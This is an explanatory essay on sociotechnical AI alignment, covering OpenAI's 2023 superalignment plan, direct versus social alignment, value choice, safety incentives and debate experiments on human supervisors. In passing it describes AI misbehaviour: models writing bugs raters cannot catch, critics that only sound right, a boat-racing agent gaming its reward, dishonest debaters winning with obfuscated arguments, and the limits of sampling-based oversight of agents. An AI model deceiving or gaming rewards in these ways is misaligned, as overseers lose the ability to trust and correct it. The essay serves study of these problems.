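# Sociotechnical alignment: what social scientists and other experts bring to superintelligence safety

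## The 2023 superalignment plan and its promise to consult outside experts

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want. People disagree about whose wants should count and what counts as wanting something. Most alignment work has dealt with chatbots and similar systems, whose output a person can read and judge. Superintelligence alignment is the much harder task of aligning an AI system far more capable than the most capable humans across most intellectual work.

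On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to work on aligning superintelligent AI. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) called the task "fundamentally a machine learning problem", and OpenAI invited machine learning researchers and engineers to apply. In a single sentence, the company added that it was also talking to interdisciplinary experts about "related sociotechnical problems". So engineers would solve the problem with advice from people who study humans and societies. Whether this division of work makes sense depends on what the problem is.

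### Why OpenAI expected human feedback to stop working

In 2023 the standard way to align a chatbot was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People mark which of several outputs from a model they prefer. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Jan Leike, who led the new team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had helped develop this method. In a long interview that summer with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he was still a little amazed at how well it had worked. People preferred a small model trained this way to GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger but lacked this training.

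Leike also thought that the method would fail for superintelligence, because it depends on raters being able to tell good output from bad. Suppose people check a model's code for bugs and catch only some of them. The model may learn to write code with no bugs, or code with no bugs that people catch, and both fit the ratings equally well. Raters also reward claims that they believe, so a model can earn credit for repeating their errors and none for a true fact about biology that they have never heard of. Leike reckoned that people could mostly keep up with the ChatGPT of 2023 because the tasks weren't that complex, but raters don't improve from year to year as AI systems do.

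### The plan: automate the researchers

OpenAI asked, "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" The company admitted that it had no answer. To find one, it planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research in place of human researchers.

Nobody knows how to align a system vastly smarter than people, but aligning one roughly as smart as a good alignment researcher looks more manageable. Under the plan, once people had done that, they would run many copies of the system to help align a somewhat smarter one, which would then help align the next. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP recorded the month the plan was announced, Leike told Filan that he expected the system to take over kinds of task rather than whole jobs. He thought that automating 99 or 99.9% of the tasks might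 increase research output ten, a hundred or a thousand times.

One objection to the plan is that people who don't know how to align a superintelligence may not recognise a good answer when a machine gives them one. Leike replied that evaluating is easier than producing, just as choosing a good smartphone takes far less skill than making one. He granted that alignment experts disagree a good deal about which research directions are promising, which makes alignment research harder to evaluate than a phone.

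OpenAI set out three technical steps for aligning the automated researcher:

1. Develop a training method that scales. This includes scalable oversight, meaning methods, usually with AI assistance, that let people judge work they could not judge unaided. A model might point out possible bugs, for instance, so that a person only has to confirm them. It also includes the study of generalisation: how a model that people have supervised on easy tasks behaves on tasks too hard for them to supervise.
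2. Validate the result. Here the plan was to automate the search for bad behaviour and also for bad "internals", the patterns inside the network that might give away deception. Leike warned against training a model on such a detector, because the likely result is a useless detector.
3. Stress-test the whole process. Researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their methods caught them. Leike's examples were deliberately dull, such as a model that secretly tries to run a piece of code that does nothing.

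The scalable oversight part of the plan still relies on people. Filan worried that the AI assistants might learn to write criticisms that merely sound right. People working with them would then become very good at catching whatever seems wrong to humans, which was the original problem with human feedback. Leike agreed that the concern was valid and said that finding out whether this happens was one of the key things to do. One of the central technical questions in a plan for machine learning engineers was therefore partly about how people are persuaded, though the announcement does not mention psychologists.

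OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical challenges in four years, by mid-2027, but it dissolved the team in May 2024. The company also promised to use 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" for the work over those four years. Leike told Wiblin that the total included both what OpenAI then had and what it had on order, and that the allocation was for the problem rather than for his team of about 20 people. Because the promised amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company bought more chips. One listener asked, through Wiblin, whether spending on making models more capable was growing faster. Leike thought the better comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, and by that measure the increase was large.

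### One sentence about everyone else

Sociotechnical issues concern a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. The accuracy of a hospital's diagnostic software is a technical issue, but sociotechnical issues include whether tired doctors still check its answers and who is responsible when they don't.

The sentence about sociotechnical problems comes straight after a list of OpenAI's other safety work, which covers the safety of current models and risks such as misuse, economic disruption, disinformation, bias, addiction and overreliance. OpenAI described the new team as an addition to this work. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) instead reported that the team's own work would revolve around those risks, which is close to the opposite of what OpenAI had written. AIwire also explained sociotechnical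 problems as issues of humans and machines working together. That explanation is too narrow because it leaves out people who never use the machines but still have to live with their effects.

OpenAI wrote that the team would focus on the machine learning challenges, while the company was "actively engaging with interdisciplinary experts" on related problems to "make sure our technical solutions consider broader human and societal concerns".

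Read literally, this gives the experts a modest job. OpenAI's technical solutions are meant to "consider" human and societal concerns, but the sentence doesn't suggest that an outside expert might tell the team it was solving the wrong problem. The sociotechnical problems are "related" to the main one, so they are not part of it.

OpenAI's recruitment notice gave the machine learning team leaders' names, a deadline, a share of computing power and the open positions. It gave no names or disciplines for the outside experts, so a reader can't tell whether "interdisciplinary experts" meant economists, philosophers or lawyers. It also didn't say how the company consulted them, whether they saw unpublished work, or what budget they had. But the notice was aimed at engineers and had no duty to describe the company's advisers, so one shouldn't read too much into its wording.

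The most serious omission in OpenAI's post is that it does not say what happens when the experts and the engineers disagree. If an economist or a psychologist says that a method should not be used even though it passes every laboratory test, someone needs the authority to decide. The closest the post comes to addressing this is a footnote saying that solving the problem would involve evidence and arguments that convince "the machine learning and safety community". OpenAI did not include the interdisciplinary experts among the people it said it had to convince.

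OpenAI wrote near the top of the same post that managing the risks of superintelligence would require "new institutions for governance" as well as alignment. It gave no deadline or computing budget for these institutions.

### What Leike said about the division of labour

In his interviews, Leike was more explicit and more modest than the post. He told Filan that a good future needs governance structures to prevent misuse, and precautions against runaway effects such as AI systems aligned with corporations that are themselves "not aligned with humans". Technical alignment came at the end of his list, and his team was taking on "just the last part", which he defined as "how to align one AI system to one set of human values". He called what the values should be, and how to import them from society, "a separate question", but said people had to answer it for the future to go well. When Filan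 asked what research by other groups would help most, Leike first named a fair and legitimate process for eliciting values from society.

Wiblin passed on a blunter question from listeners, who asked what gave OpenAI the right to develop such systems without democratic input. Leike called the question excellent and said that humanity had to have a say, but added, "This is not what the Superalignment team does".

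Four months before the announcement, Leike had already published a proposal on his personal blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, for importing society's values into AI systems. He starts with questions such as whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke and what it should say about abortion, then turns to future AI systems that help decide which drugs are safe to approve. The post also circulates in a Korean translation, Leike's *사회적가치도입을위한제안* (2023). In an opening disclaimer, he writes that he is not a social scientist, that several disciplines have important things to say on the subject, and that the ideas are his own and not necessarily the company's.

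So it is wrong to charge Leike, OpenAI's alignment lead, with thinking that machine learning was enough. He thought the technical work could be separated from the choice of values, and there is a decent case for that. A method that can point an AI system at any given set of values is useful whoever chooses the values, and without such a method the choice makes no difference. Leike also believed that language models had already learned a good deal about what people care about from the text they were trained on, and that the hard part was making them act on it. He and Filan agreed that a model could be like a very competent sociopath, who knows exactly what everyone wants and decides to do something else. If that is the real danger, better knowledge of human values won't remove it.

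But the separation is less complete than this suggests, and some of the best evidence comes from Leike. He told Filan that learning from human feedback tends to push a model towards the most common preference among the raters, so a lot depends on how the company picked them. That choice about whose views count is part of the technical method, and engineers make it even if they ignore it.

He also said he worried most about a situation in which a company has a powerful system that is probably aligned, a few experts are still uneasy, and every week of delay costs about a billion dollars. His remedy was to get much better at measuring alignment. That would help, but it can't settle how much remaining doubt is acceptable or give anyone in the company the power to delay despite the cost.

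When Leike described the team's hiring plans to Wiblin, he followed the division closely and didn't mention social scientists. He said that researchers and engineers alike would write code and run experiments, and that the core expertise the team needed was machine learning. He acknowledged that "there's also so many non-machine learning aspects to this problem", and concluded from this that people with unusual backgrounds who had *switched into* machine learning would be especially valuable. Wiblin also asked whether the team needed anyone from outside machine learning and research, meaning operations, communications and legal staff, and Leike pointed such people to OpenAI in general.

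### Two meanings of "sociotechnical alignment"

Writers on AI safety use the word "sociotechnical" freely, and using it commits them to little. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, has contributors from the Future of Life Institute, the Allen Institute for AI and the AI & Democracy Foundation. But "sociotechnical alignment" can mean two rather different things.

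OpenAI's sentence fits the added-concern meaning, in which making an AI system do what its operators intend is a technical problem, and separate social problems also need attention. On this view, an expert on society can improve the solution but has no particular say in what the problem is.

In the whole-system sense, both the AI system and its social setting have to be made safe, together. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, describes technical alignment as faithfully carrying out the operator's intentions, and sociotechnical alignment as aligning whole sociotechnical systems "with collective welfare". He draws on the full-stack alignment framework, which has three layers: the AI system, the organisation that deploys it and the wider institutions of society. A model can behave exactly as its makers intended and still do harm because the organisation running it has an exploitative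 business model. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, go further, arguing that the most powerful systems in the world today are governments, firms and NGOs, and that these too have to act in line with the will of humanity.

The whole-system meaning has its own weaknesses. Wa Nkongolo writes that the technical approach assumes a system is safe if it does what it is told. Some engineers may think so, but the leader of the best-known technical alignment team told two interviewers otherwise. Wa Nkongolo's paper is also a work of theory and policy comparison. An engineer can quickly check whether an oversight method catches a planted bug, but "collective welfare" is much harder to test for because there is no agreed measure of whether a society is better off. A team that took on all three layers at once might also struggle to decide what to do first.

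The choice of meaning still changes how we judge real cases. Leike gives the example of AI systems that faithfully serve corporations whose aims are bad for people. On the added-concern meaning, the alignment team has done its job and whoever was supposed to govern the corporations has failed. But on the whole-system meaning, alignment itself has failed, and the economists and lawyers who might have foreseen this failure should have helped define the alignment problem from the start.

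## Why a system that follows instructions can still harm society

If an AI system faithfully serves a corporation whose aims harm people, making the system more obedient won't prevent the harm. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment, which people often conflate. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of how this affects others. It has social alignment if its goals also fit those of the wider society, including everyone the system affects.

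They illustrate the difference with a man called Mark, who builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network. The model works, but it also makes users more politically polarised. In one version, Mark is dismayed by this. He gave the model too narrow a goal, so direct alignment failed. In another, he finds out and carries on. The model is doing what its operator wants, so the failure is social. The model and its effects are identical in both versions, so an engineer who examined only the model couldn't tell which kind of failure it was.

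### An obedient assistant and 20 other people

Suppose an AI assistant reserves every free appointment at a clinic so that its user can pick one later, which makes 20 other patients wait longer. The assistant has followed its instructions perfectly, but if its user gains 10 units of benefit and each of the other patients loses 1, society is 10 units worse off.

Economists call the patients' loss an externality, meaning an effect on people who didn't agree to it and aren't compensated by whoever benefits. Training the assistant to follow instructions more accurately doesn't reduce this loss and can increase it. If an older version succeeded only half the time and did no harm when it failed, it left society 5 units worse off on average, compared with 10 for the improved version.

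It would help if the clinic charged the user 1 unit for each of the 20 patients he delays. He would then pay 20 to gain 10, so he would give up the idea. A user with an emergency, to whom the appointments are worth 30, would still pay, and society would come out 10 ahead. This is why Korinek and Balwit want externalities weighed rather than eliminated, and prefer taxes to bans where some of the activity is worthwhile.

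A law's effect depends on how well it is enforced. If the clinic catches one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 40 units to outweigh a gain of 10. A norm may work through the user's conscience. He will leave the appointments alone if he gives each stranger's loss more than half the weight he gives his own. Korinek and Balwit think informal norms are most effective within human communities, because such norms reach companies and governments only through the people in them.

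Engineers could also build the assistant to refuse. Korinek and Balwit favour imposing some norms directly on AI systems, for cases where the operator ignores society's norms or can't fully control the system. They point out that a lending algorithm is easier to check for bias than the decisions of individual loan officers. So part of the remedy can be technical, but someone still has to decide what the assistant should refuse, and they can't get that from the user's instructions.

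The figure of minus 10 also depends on an unstated assumption that we may add one person's gain to other people's losses. A utilitarian would add them, but a follower of the philosopher John Rawls might look only at how the worst-off person fares. By that standard, the act is an improvement if the user is much poorer than the 20 patients and remains poorer afterward.

Voting doesn't reliably settle such disputes. Suppose three people rank options A, B and C from best to worst. One ranks them ABC, another BCA, and the third CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no option beats both of the others. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that every general method of combining people's rankings has some problem of this kind, unless one person dictates the result.

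Korinek and Balwit therefore do not require a full ranking. Under their definition, an AI system violates social alignment when it makes a choice that society generally agrees is the wrong one. The definition does not cover choices on which society is split. It also allows some harm. A company whose AI system wins customers from a rival imposes a large cost on that rival, but society accepts such competition as long as consumers benefit and the company obeys the law. An externality alone therefore does not show social misalignment.

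The arithmetic shows that society can still suffer a net loss when a system obeys perfectly. It doesn't show that new rules are needed, because existing laws already apply to AI systems through the people who operate them. For instance, a civilian may not program a robot to kill someone. Korinek and Balwit reply that new capabilities can make old rules inadequate. When surveillance took a lot of labour, governments kept it for important targets, and a legal limit on mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI greatly reduces the labour required, so the old protection disappears without anyone breaking or repealing a law. Some researchers fear a broader process called gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over their institutions as AI systems take over the work.

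### What instructions leave out

The instruction in the clinic example was clear, but instructions usually have gaps, which people fill with knowledge that nobody wrote down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this with the problem of incomplete contracts, which lawyers and economists have studied for decades. A seller might agree to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, under a contract that doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

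People leave such gaps for several reasons. They can't foresee everything, writing down what they do foresee takes time and money, and some conditions can't be proved in court. Sometimes they prefer to wait and renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers face the same limits when they write a reward function, the numerical score that an AI system learns to maximise. They call the resulting errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle round the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race.

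Their main example is a robot that earns its reward by moving boxes across a room. After training, someone puts a vase in its path. The reward function doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract also doesn't mention vases would walk around it. She knows her employer might charge her for the damage or fire her, and she would probably feel bad about breaking it. The law and customs around her in effect add a term to her contract.

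A designer can't solve this by adding the rule "don't break vases". The boxes might hold medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, in which case the vase hardly matters. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that programming a community's norms one by one is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want AI systems that can predict when a community would condemn an action and count that against taking it.

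They also take a more practical lesson from economics. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, teachers spend more time on test preparation and less on skills that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may produce better teaching. Similarly, designers of a self-driving car may do better to reward speed less than they could, because they can't measure cooperative driving well and a strong reward for speed would make the car less cooperative.

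The paper came out in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and its claim that AI objectives lack outside support is weaker now. Language models have learned a great deal about human customs from text, as Leike pointed out, and a robot running on a current model would probably go around the vase. But a model that has learned a norm may not give it weight when choosing what to do. The worker does so partly because other people can punish her, and those penalties don't carry over easily to a machine.

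People who disagree about what a contract implies can ask a court, but when the principles for a chatbot conflict, someone who rates its outputs often decides, and no one may notice. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares these raters to judges and argues that current methods give them too much discretion and no scrutiny. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that in much of this rating data the principles either conflict or don't favour any answer. He adds that a company can miss the resulting failures if it audits a fixed set of texts, because many of these judgments only show up in the responses a model generates in use.

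Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield "conjecture" at one point that a robust solution to alignment needs norms from outside the reward function, but in their conclusion they present this as inevitable. The weaker claim seems about right. Their argument still applies more widely than the clinic example, because it covers an engineer who cares only about the operator. A robot that breaks its owner's vase has failed its owner, and to prevent that, the engineer needs to know something about the customs of the people around the robot.

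### Whose values count

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, questions the hope that the technical problem can be solved first, in a way that lets people load whatever values they like later. Someone could accept all the points above and still hold this hope, which Gabriel calls the "simple thesis." Gabriel gives two reasons to doubt it, one much stronger than the other.

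The weaker reason is that the method may favour some values over others. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. That resembles utilitarianism, which tells people to produce as much happiness as possible. It looks less like a morality of rights, on which some acts are wrong however much good they do. Gabriel says only that it may be difficult to make such a system respect rights reliably. Engineers can attach heavy penalties to violations, and raters can bring any moral view to their ratings. The worry still has some basis, because there is a pull towards the most common preference among raters, as Leike conceded. This amounts to a majority vote that nobody chose for moral reasons.

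Gabriel's better reason is that a system can't get its values from data until someone has chosen the data. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers people's goals from their behaviour, so someone must decide whose behaviour to include and whether to leave out sociopaths or fundamentalists. Even a complete record of what people do wouldn't settle what a system *ought* to do, since people can be wrong. This argument holds however much machine learning improves.

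The choice doesn't go away when there is only one user. Gabriel lists six things that alignment could aim at. Take a man with a gambling problem who tells his assistant to bet his rent money on a horse:

| Target | What the assistant does | The bet |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he tells it to do | Places it |
| Expressed intentions | What he means by his instruction | Places it, and avoids silly errors such as the wrong race |
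| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour suggests he prefers | Places it, and perhaps suggests another |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | Probably doesn't place it |
| Interests | What is best for him | Doesn't place it |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as he or his society defines this | Depends on how they weigh freedom against harm |

An engineer who says "do what the user wants" still has to pick a row, and the rows lead to quite different products. Some people would find the assistant that protects the gambler insufferable, while others would find the obedient one predatory.

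Gabriel looks for a fair way to choose principles for AI, rather than trying to discover the true moral theory and program it in. People who reason carefully still disagree about morality, so a powerful system built on one doctrine would force it on everyone else. The principles might come from human rights that many cultures already endorse, from what people would agree to if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society, or from voting and public discussion. Developers have since tried several ways of collecting the public's values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise favours principles produced by a fair process of social deliberation.

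Agreement on principles can be more limited than it appears. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. It also found substantial disagreement about what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia had little representation.

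When people disagree about which values to follow, it helps to ask which process should decide, though this doesn't end the argument because people also disagree about what makes a process fair. Voters who can't agree on abortion can often agree on how to count votes, and the loser of a fair vote has a reason to accept the result.

### Why developers spend too little on safety

In a short talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger raises a problem about money rather than about what an AI system aims at. Safety is expensive, he says, and it is also a common good, so people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it.

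Suppose a safety measure costs a developer 10 units and brings 1 unit of benefit to each of 21 people, including the developer. Society gains 11 units overall, but the developer loses 9. A rival who skips the measure saves 10 units and still benefits from everyone else's caution. Each developer might sincerely prefer that all of them take the measure and still not take it alone.

Krueger expects human review to become a safety measure that especially disadvantages the developers who use it. An organisation may take weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next. If an AI system can make the same decision in milliseconds, a careful developer falls further behind careless competitors each time it waits for human review.

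Krueger also describes a "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned AI system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful and profitable before it becomes trustworthy, so developers deploy it and total risk may rise. Krueger imagines a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars and has a one in a million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people in the world, that is 8,000 expected deaths, or $125,000 of revenue per death. The developer's own risk of dying is one in a million, which many people would accept for a billion dollars.

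The argument about incentives is ordinary economics. It holds for the parts of safety that developers can't charge for, but it doesn't show that they underinvest in every part of alignment. Customers like systems that follow their instructions. Raters preferred models trained with human feedback, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to develop the method. Companies would probably supply the obedience that customers notice, but too little protection against rare disasters or harm to people who aren't customers. The ditch is more speculative, since Krueger gives no evidence of how wide it is or where current systems stand.

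The usual remedies also fail for the most extreme harms. A fine for causing human extinction would not deter anyone, because no one would be left to collect it. Governments would have to act beforehand, based on the risk, which requires a way to measure it.

### The case for keeping the problems apart

An engineer could accept every argument above and still think that alignment should mean only direct alignment. Korinek and Balwit quote such a definition from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who calls an AI system aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants.

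A narrow problem is easier to work on, because researchers can test their methods on faults they planted themselves. If "aligned" also means "good for society", two researchers with different politics can disagree about whether the same result is a success. The broad use of the word could also cause a backlash. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Casper quotes Christiano's worry that companies will use alignment methods to make extremely cautious and inoffensive chatbots, and that people annoyed by them will turn against alignment itself. Casper accepts the worry but rejects the idea that work on existential safety is separate from work on nearer-term problems.

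Governance also needs direct alignment. The clinic's fee stops the user from wanting the appointments, but that helps only if the assistant stops when he tells it to. Korinek and Balwit say that laws that act through operators are likewise enough only if both the operators comply with the norms and the AI systems comply with the operators. If a superintelligence ignores everyone, laws make little difference. Someone who works full time on obedience may therefore be doing the most useful thing they can for social alignment.

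There is also a democratic argument for the split. An engineer who builds society's goals into a system may misunderstand them, and Korinek and Balwit warn that even a perfect altruist who makes this mistake becomes a dictator. It may be safer for engineers to build systems that follow their operators' instructions and for legislatures to decide what operators may do.

The same caution applies to placing restrictions inside the model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* presents critics' claim that such restrictions can block useful applications while preventing little harm.

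This is a strong case, because we don't ask brake engineers to set speed limits, and we would be worse off if they stopped working on brakes to debate what the limits should be.

### The case against the split

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published in *Science* in the summer of OpenAI's announcement. They wrote that "only a sociotechnical approach" could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar explains that this means considering the risks of AI as a technical system in the context of the larger systems it is part of.

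Engineers in other fields have reached a similar view. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on decades of work on accidents in partly automated systems, especially by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. In this tradition, safety is a property of the whole arrangement of equipment, people and institutions, and technical choices about a model alone can't ensure it.

Defenders of the split can agree with much of this, since the division of labour doesn't depend on good models being enough. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (Critch, 2024) warns researchers that no technical field is certain to help humanity regardless of how people apply the results. The same is true of brakes, but that doesn't mean brake engineering should merge with traffic law. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects to arbitrary distinctions between kinds of harm from AI. But the line between direct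 and social alignment isn't arbitrary, because the remedies differ. An assistant that hears its user better would not help the 20 patients, and a fee would not correct one that misheard.

Timing is a more serious problem for dividing the work between technical research and governance. The division assumes that governance can deal with whatever technical research leaves unsolved, and the record is not encouraging. Krueger points out that scientists have agreed about climate change for roughly 40 years, and emissions are a textbook externality with a well-known remedy. OpenAI gave its superalignment team four years to solve the technical problem. If the technical work finishes on schedule and the political work takes decades, we will have very obedient systems in a society that hasn't decided what operators may do with them.

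The other serious objection is that engineers make social decisions when they choose a technical target, even if they think the target is neutral. A blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute gives an example from car safety. Engineers designed seatbelts and crash test dummies for the average male body and assumed these designs would protect everyone equally. According to the institute, women died at much higher rates as a result, though nobody had set out to make cars safer for men. A better dummy is a technical fix, but someone first had to ask whose body the dummy represented.

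"Do what the operator wants" has the same kind of gap, because a chatbot could have several operators. One person types the request, a company may have built a product around the model, and the developer trained it. They often want different things. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, note that most technical discussion assumes one person and one AI agent, which leaves out the question of whose wishes the AI should follow.

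Krueger says that if everybody woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow, our laws and norms couldn't cope, because people would exploit flaws they aren't clever enough to find now. If only Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, woke up a million times smarter, he says, power would become extremely concentrated. A superintelligence that obeys every user resembles the first case, and one that obeys only its developer resembles the second.

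A machine learning team can study how to make a system follow a given person without deciding who that person should be. But before the team trains a real system, someone has to decide whom the system will follow when the user and the developer disagree. With a superintelligence, that choice is largely about who holds power.

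## Experiments on the people who supervise AI

Once someone has decided whom an AI system should follow, the system still has to learn what that person wants. It learns this largely from people's judgements of its output. Because those judgements are part of the training method, people's errors become the system's errors. Similarly, a thermostat that reads two degrees low will make a room two degrees too warm, however good the boiler is. The most technical reason for hiring social scientists is that someone has to measure these errors.

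In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued that a background in machine learning wasn't enough for the experiments that alignment needed. They called for psychologists, economists, political scientists and others who know how to run careful experiments on people. In a companion post with the same title, OpenAI (2019) said it planned to hire social scientists to work on this full time. The company announced its superalignment team four years later.

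### Learning values by asking questions

Irving and Askell assume that human values are too complicated to write down as rules. People can still judge particular cases, so researchers can ask them many questions about whether one action or outcome is better than another. The AI system then learns from the answers, much as a chatbot learns from people's ratings of its responses.

If people answered every question accurately, only the machine learning problems would remain. Irving and Askell give four reasons to expect that they won't. People have biases, including a preference for their own group. They often lack the knowledge a question requires. For example, deciding whether an injury was malpractice takes knowledge of both medicine and law. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more thinking than a person can do. Sometimes the right answer depends on local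 custom, so a researcher who asks what people usually do may miss what the community thinks they *should* do.

The wording of a question can also affect people's answers. OpenAI pointed to research in which including the word "morally" in a question could change how wrong people judged an action to be.

Ideally, researchers would collect the answers people would give if they knew everything relevant, had unlimited time to think and had corrected their biases. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. Nobody can observe it, and Irving and Askell weren't sure it is even well defined for real people, whose moral judgements come from a messy process in which reasoning plays a limited part.

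### How debate is supposed to help

They propose getting closer to it through debate, a method Irving and others introduced in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so engineers can train them against each other, as they do with systems that play Go.

Suppose you ask two AI systems where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The Alaska system points out that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the Bali system replies that the express service takes only two weeks, and the Alaska system has nothing to add. You might never have thought of the passport, but you can follow the argument and choose Bali. The exchange is also evidence about arguments neither system made. If the Alaska system is good at predicting which arguments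 will win and chose the one about the passport, its other arguments were probably worse.

This depends on the hypothesis that telling the truth is the best way to win. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the underlying assumption as truth being easier to argue for than falsehood. This may well be true with a good judge, since a liar has to keep a false story consistent while an opponent looks for contradictions. But Irving and Askell warned that debate could amplify a judge's weaknesses as well as her strengths. A biased judge who is willing to listen may become less biased, but one who enjoys hearing his prejudices confirmed will reward the system that confirms them, and training will make the system very good at it. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works only if the judge's ability is above some threshold, and they didn't know whether people are above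 it.

### People in place of machines

In 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people act as both the debaters and the judge. These experiments involve no machine learning, so a psychologist can run them.

In Irving and Askell's prototype, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. The debaters can draw rectangles on the image and say whatever they like about the contents, and at the end each may reveal one real pixel. In informal play the honest debater usually won, by forcing the liar into claims about smaller and smaller regions until a single pixel exposed the lie. Irving and Askell were wary of the result because a judge could also expose the liar by giving both players 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. That works because people struggle to lie fluently at speed,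 which might not be true of an AI system.

Experts also held a few debates on theoretical computer science. In one, the judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater didn't notice, and the judge chose the dishonest debater. In a later debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them got the right answer. These were demonstrations with a handful of people, but they showed that the format of a debate matters a great deal.

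The experiment needs questions whose answers the researchers know and the judges don't. The debaters have to know more than the judge, but she needs a few facts she can check. If they debated a coin toss that only they had seen, for example, she would have no way to tell who was lying. The experiment also needs good liars, because it tests whether honesty is the winning strategy. Researchers would learn little about AI if honest debaters won only because experts have little practice at lying.

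In later human studies at OpenAI, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are very hard to find. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites a 2020 report by Barnes on these findings. To counter the ambiguity, Barnes and Christiano proposed a form of cross-examination that uses a snapshot of a debater's earlier mental state. Engineers can save such a snapshot of a program but not of a person, so experiments with people standing in for AI debaters can't test every part of a debate method.

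### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues including Irving, makes a broader case. It argues that human judgements enter at every stage of alignment training, from curating the data to overseeing a system while it works. It names five bottlenecks: people's judgements are biased and shift with context, their values differ and conflict, they can attend to only so much output, they have trouble reasoning about alternatives that never happened, and they struggle to check work beyond their expertise. The AISI agenda suggests experiments that bear on all five.

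Biased judgement does more damage than careless judgement. If raters slip at random, their mistakes tend to cancel out over many ratings. But if 60 of every 100 raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, collecting ten times as many ratings will only train the reward model more reliably to favour confident answers. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by three of the same authors and others, lists other biases that psychologists have studied for decades. An irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, and a number they have just seen can pull their estimates towards it. People also tend to stop searching once they find a good enough answer.

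AISI proposes giving more weight to confident ratings, or to raters whose confidence is a good guide to their accuracy, and pooling the answers of several raters. Pooling can make answers less accurate when raters are usually wrong. If three raters err independently, their majority will be right 65% of the time when each has a 60% chance of being right, but only 35% of the time when each has a 40% chance. AISI also wants to know whether raters do better after discussing a question or spending longer on it, though slower raters produce less training data.

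Some disagreement comes from people's different values rather than from error. Training tends to favour the most common preference, as Leike conceded, so if 60% of raters enjoy jokes about religion and 40% find them offensive, a chatbot may tell such jokes to everyone. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys work that treats this as a problem of collective choice, so that engineers choose a rule for combining judgements openly rather than by accident. AISI's proposed trials of discussion could also help, because a disagreement that disappears once raters have compared what they know probably wasn't about values. If the disagreement survives, Irving and Askell suggest that the system either choose something reasonable on every view or hand the question back to people.

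Limited attention is the easiest bottleneck to quantify. Suppose an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a supervisor checks 200 at random. Each harmful action has a 2% chance of being checked, so she has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of seeing at least one. To raise that to 95%, she would have to check about 2,600 actions a day.

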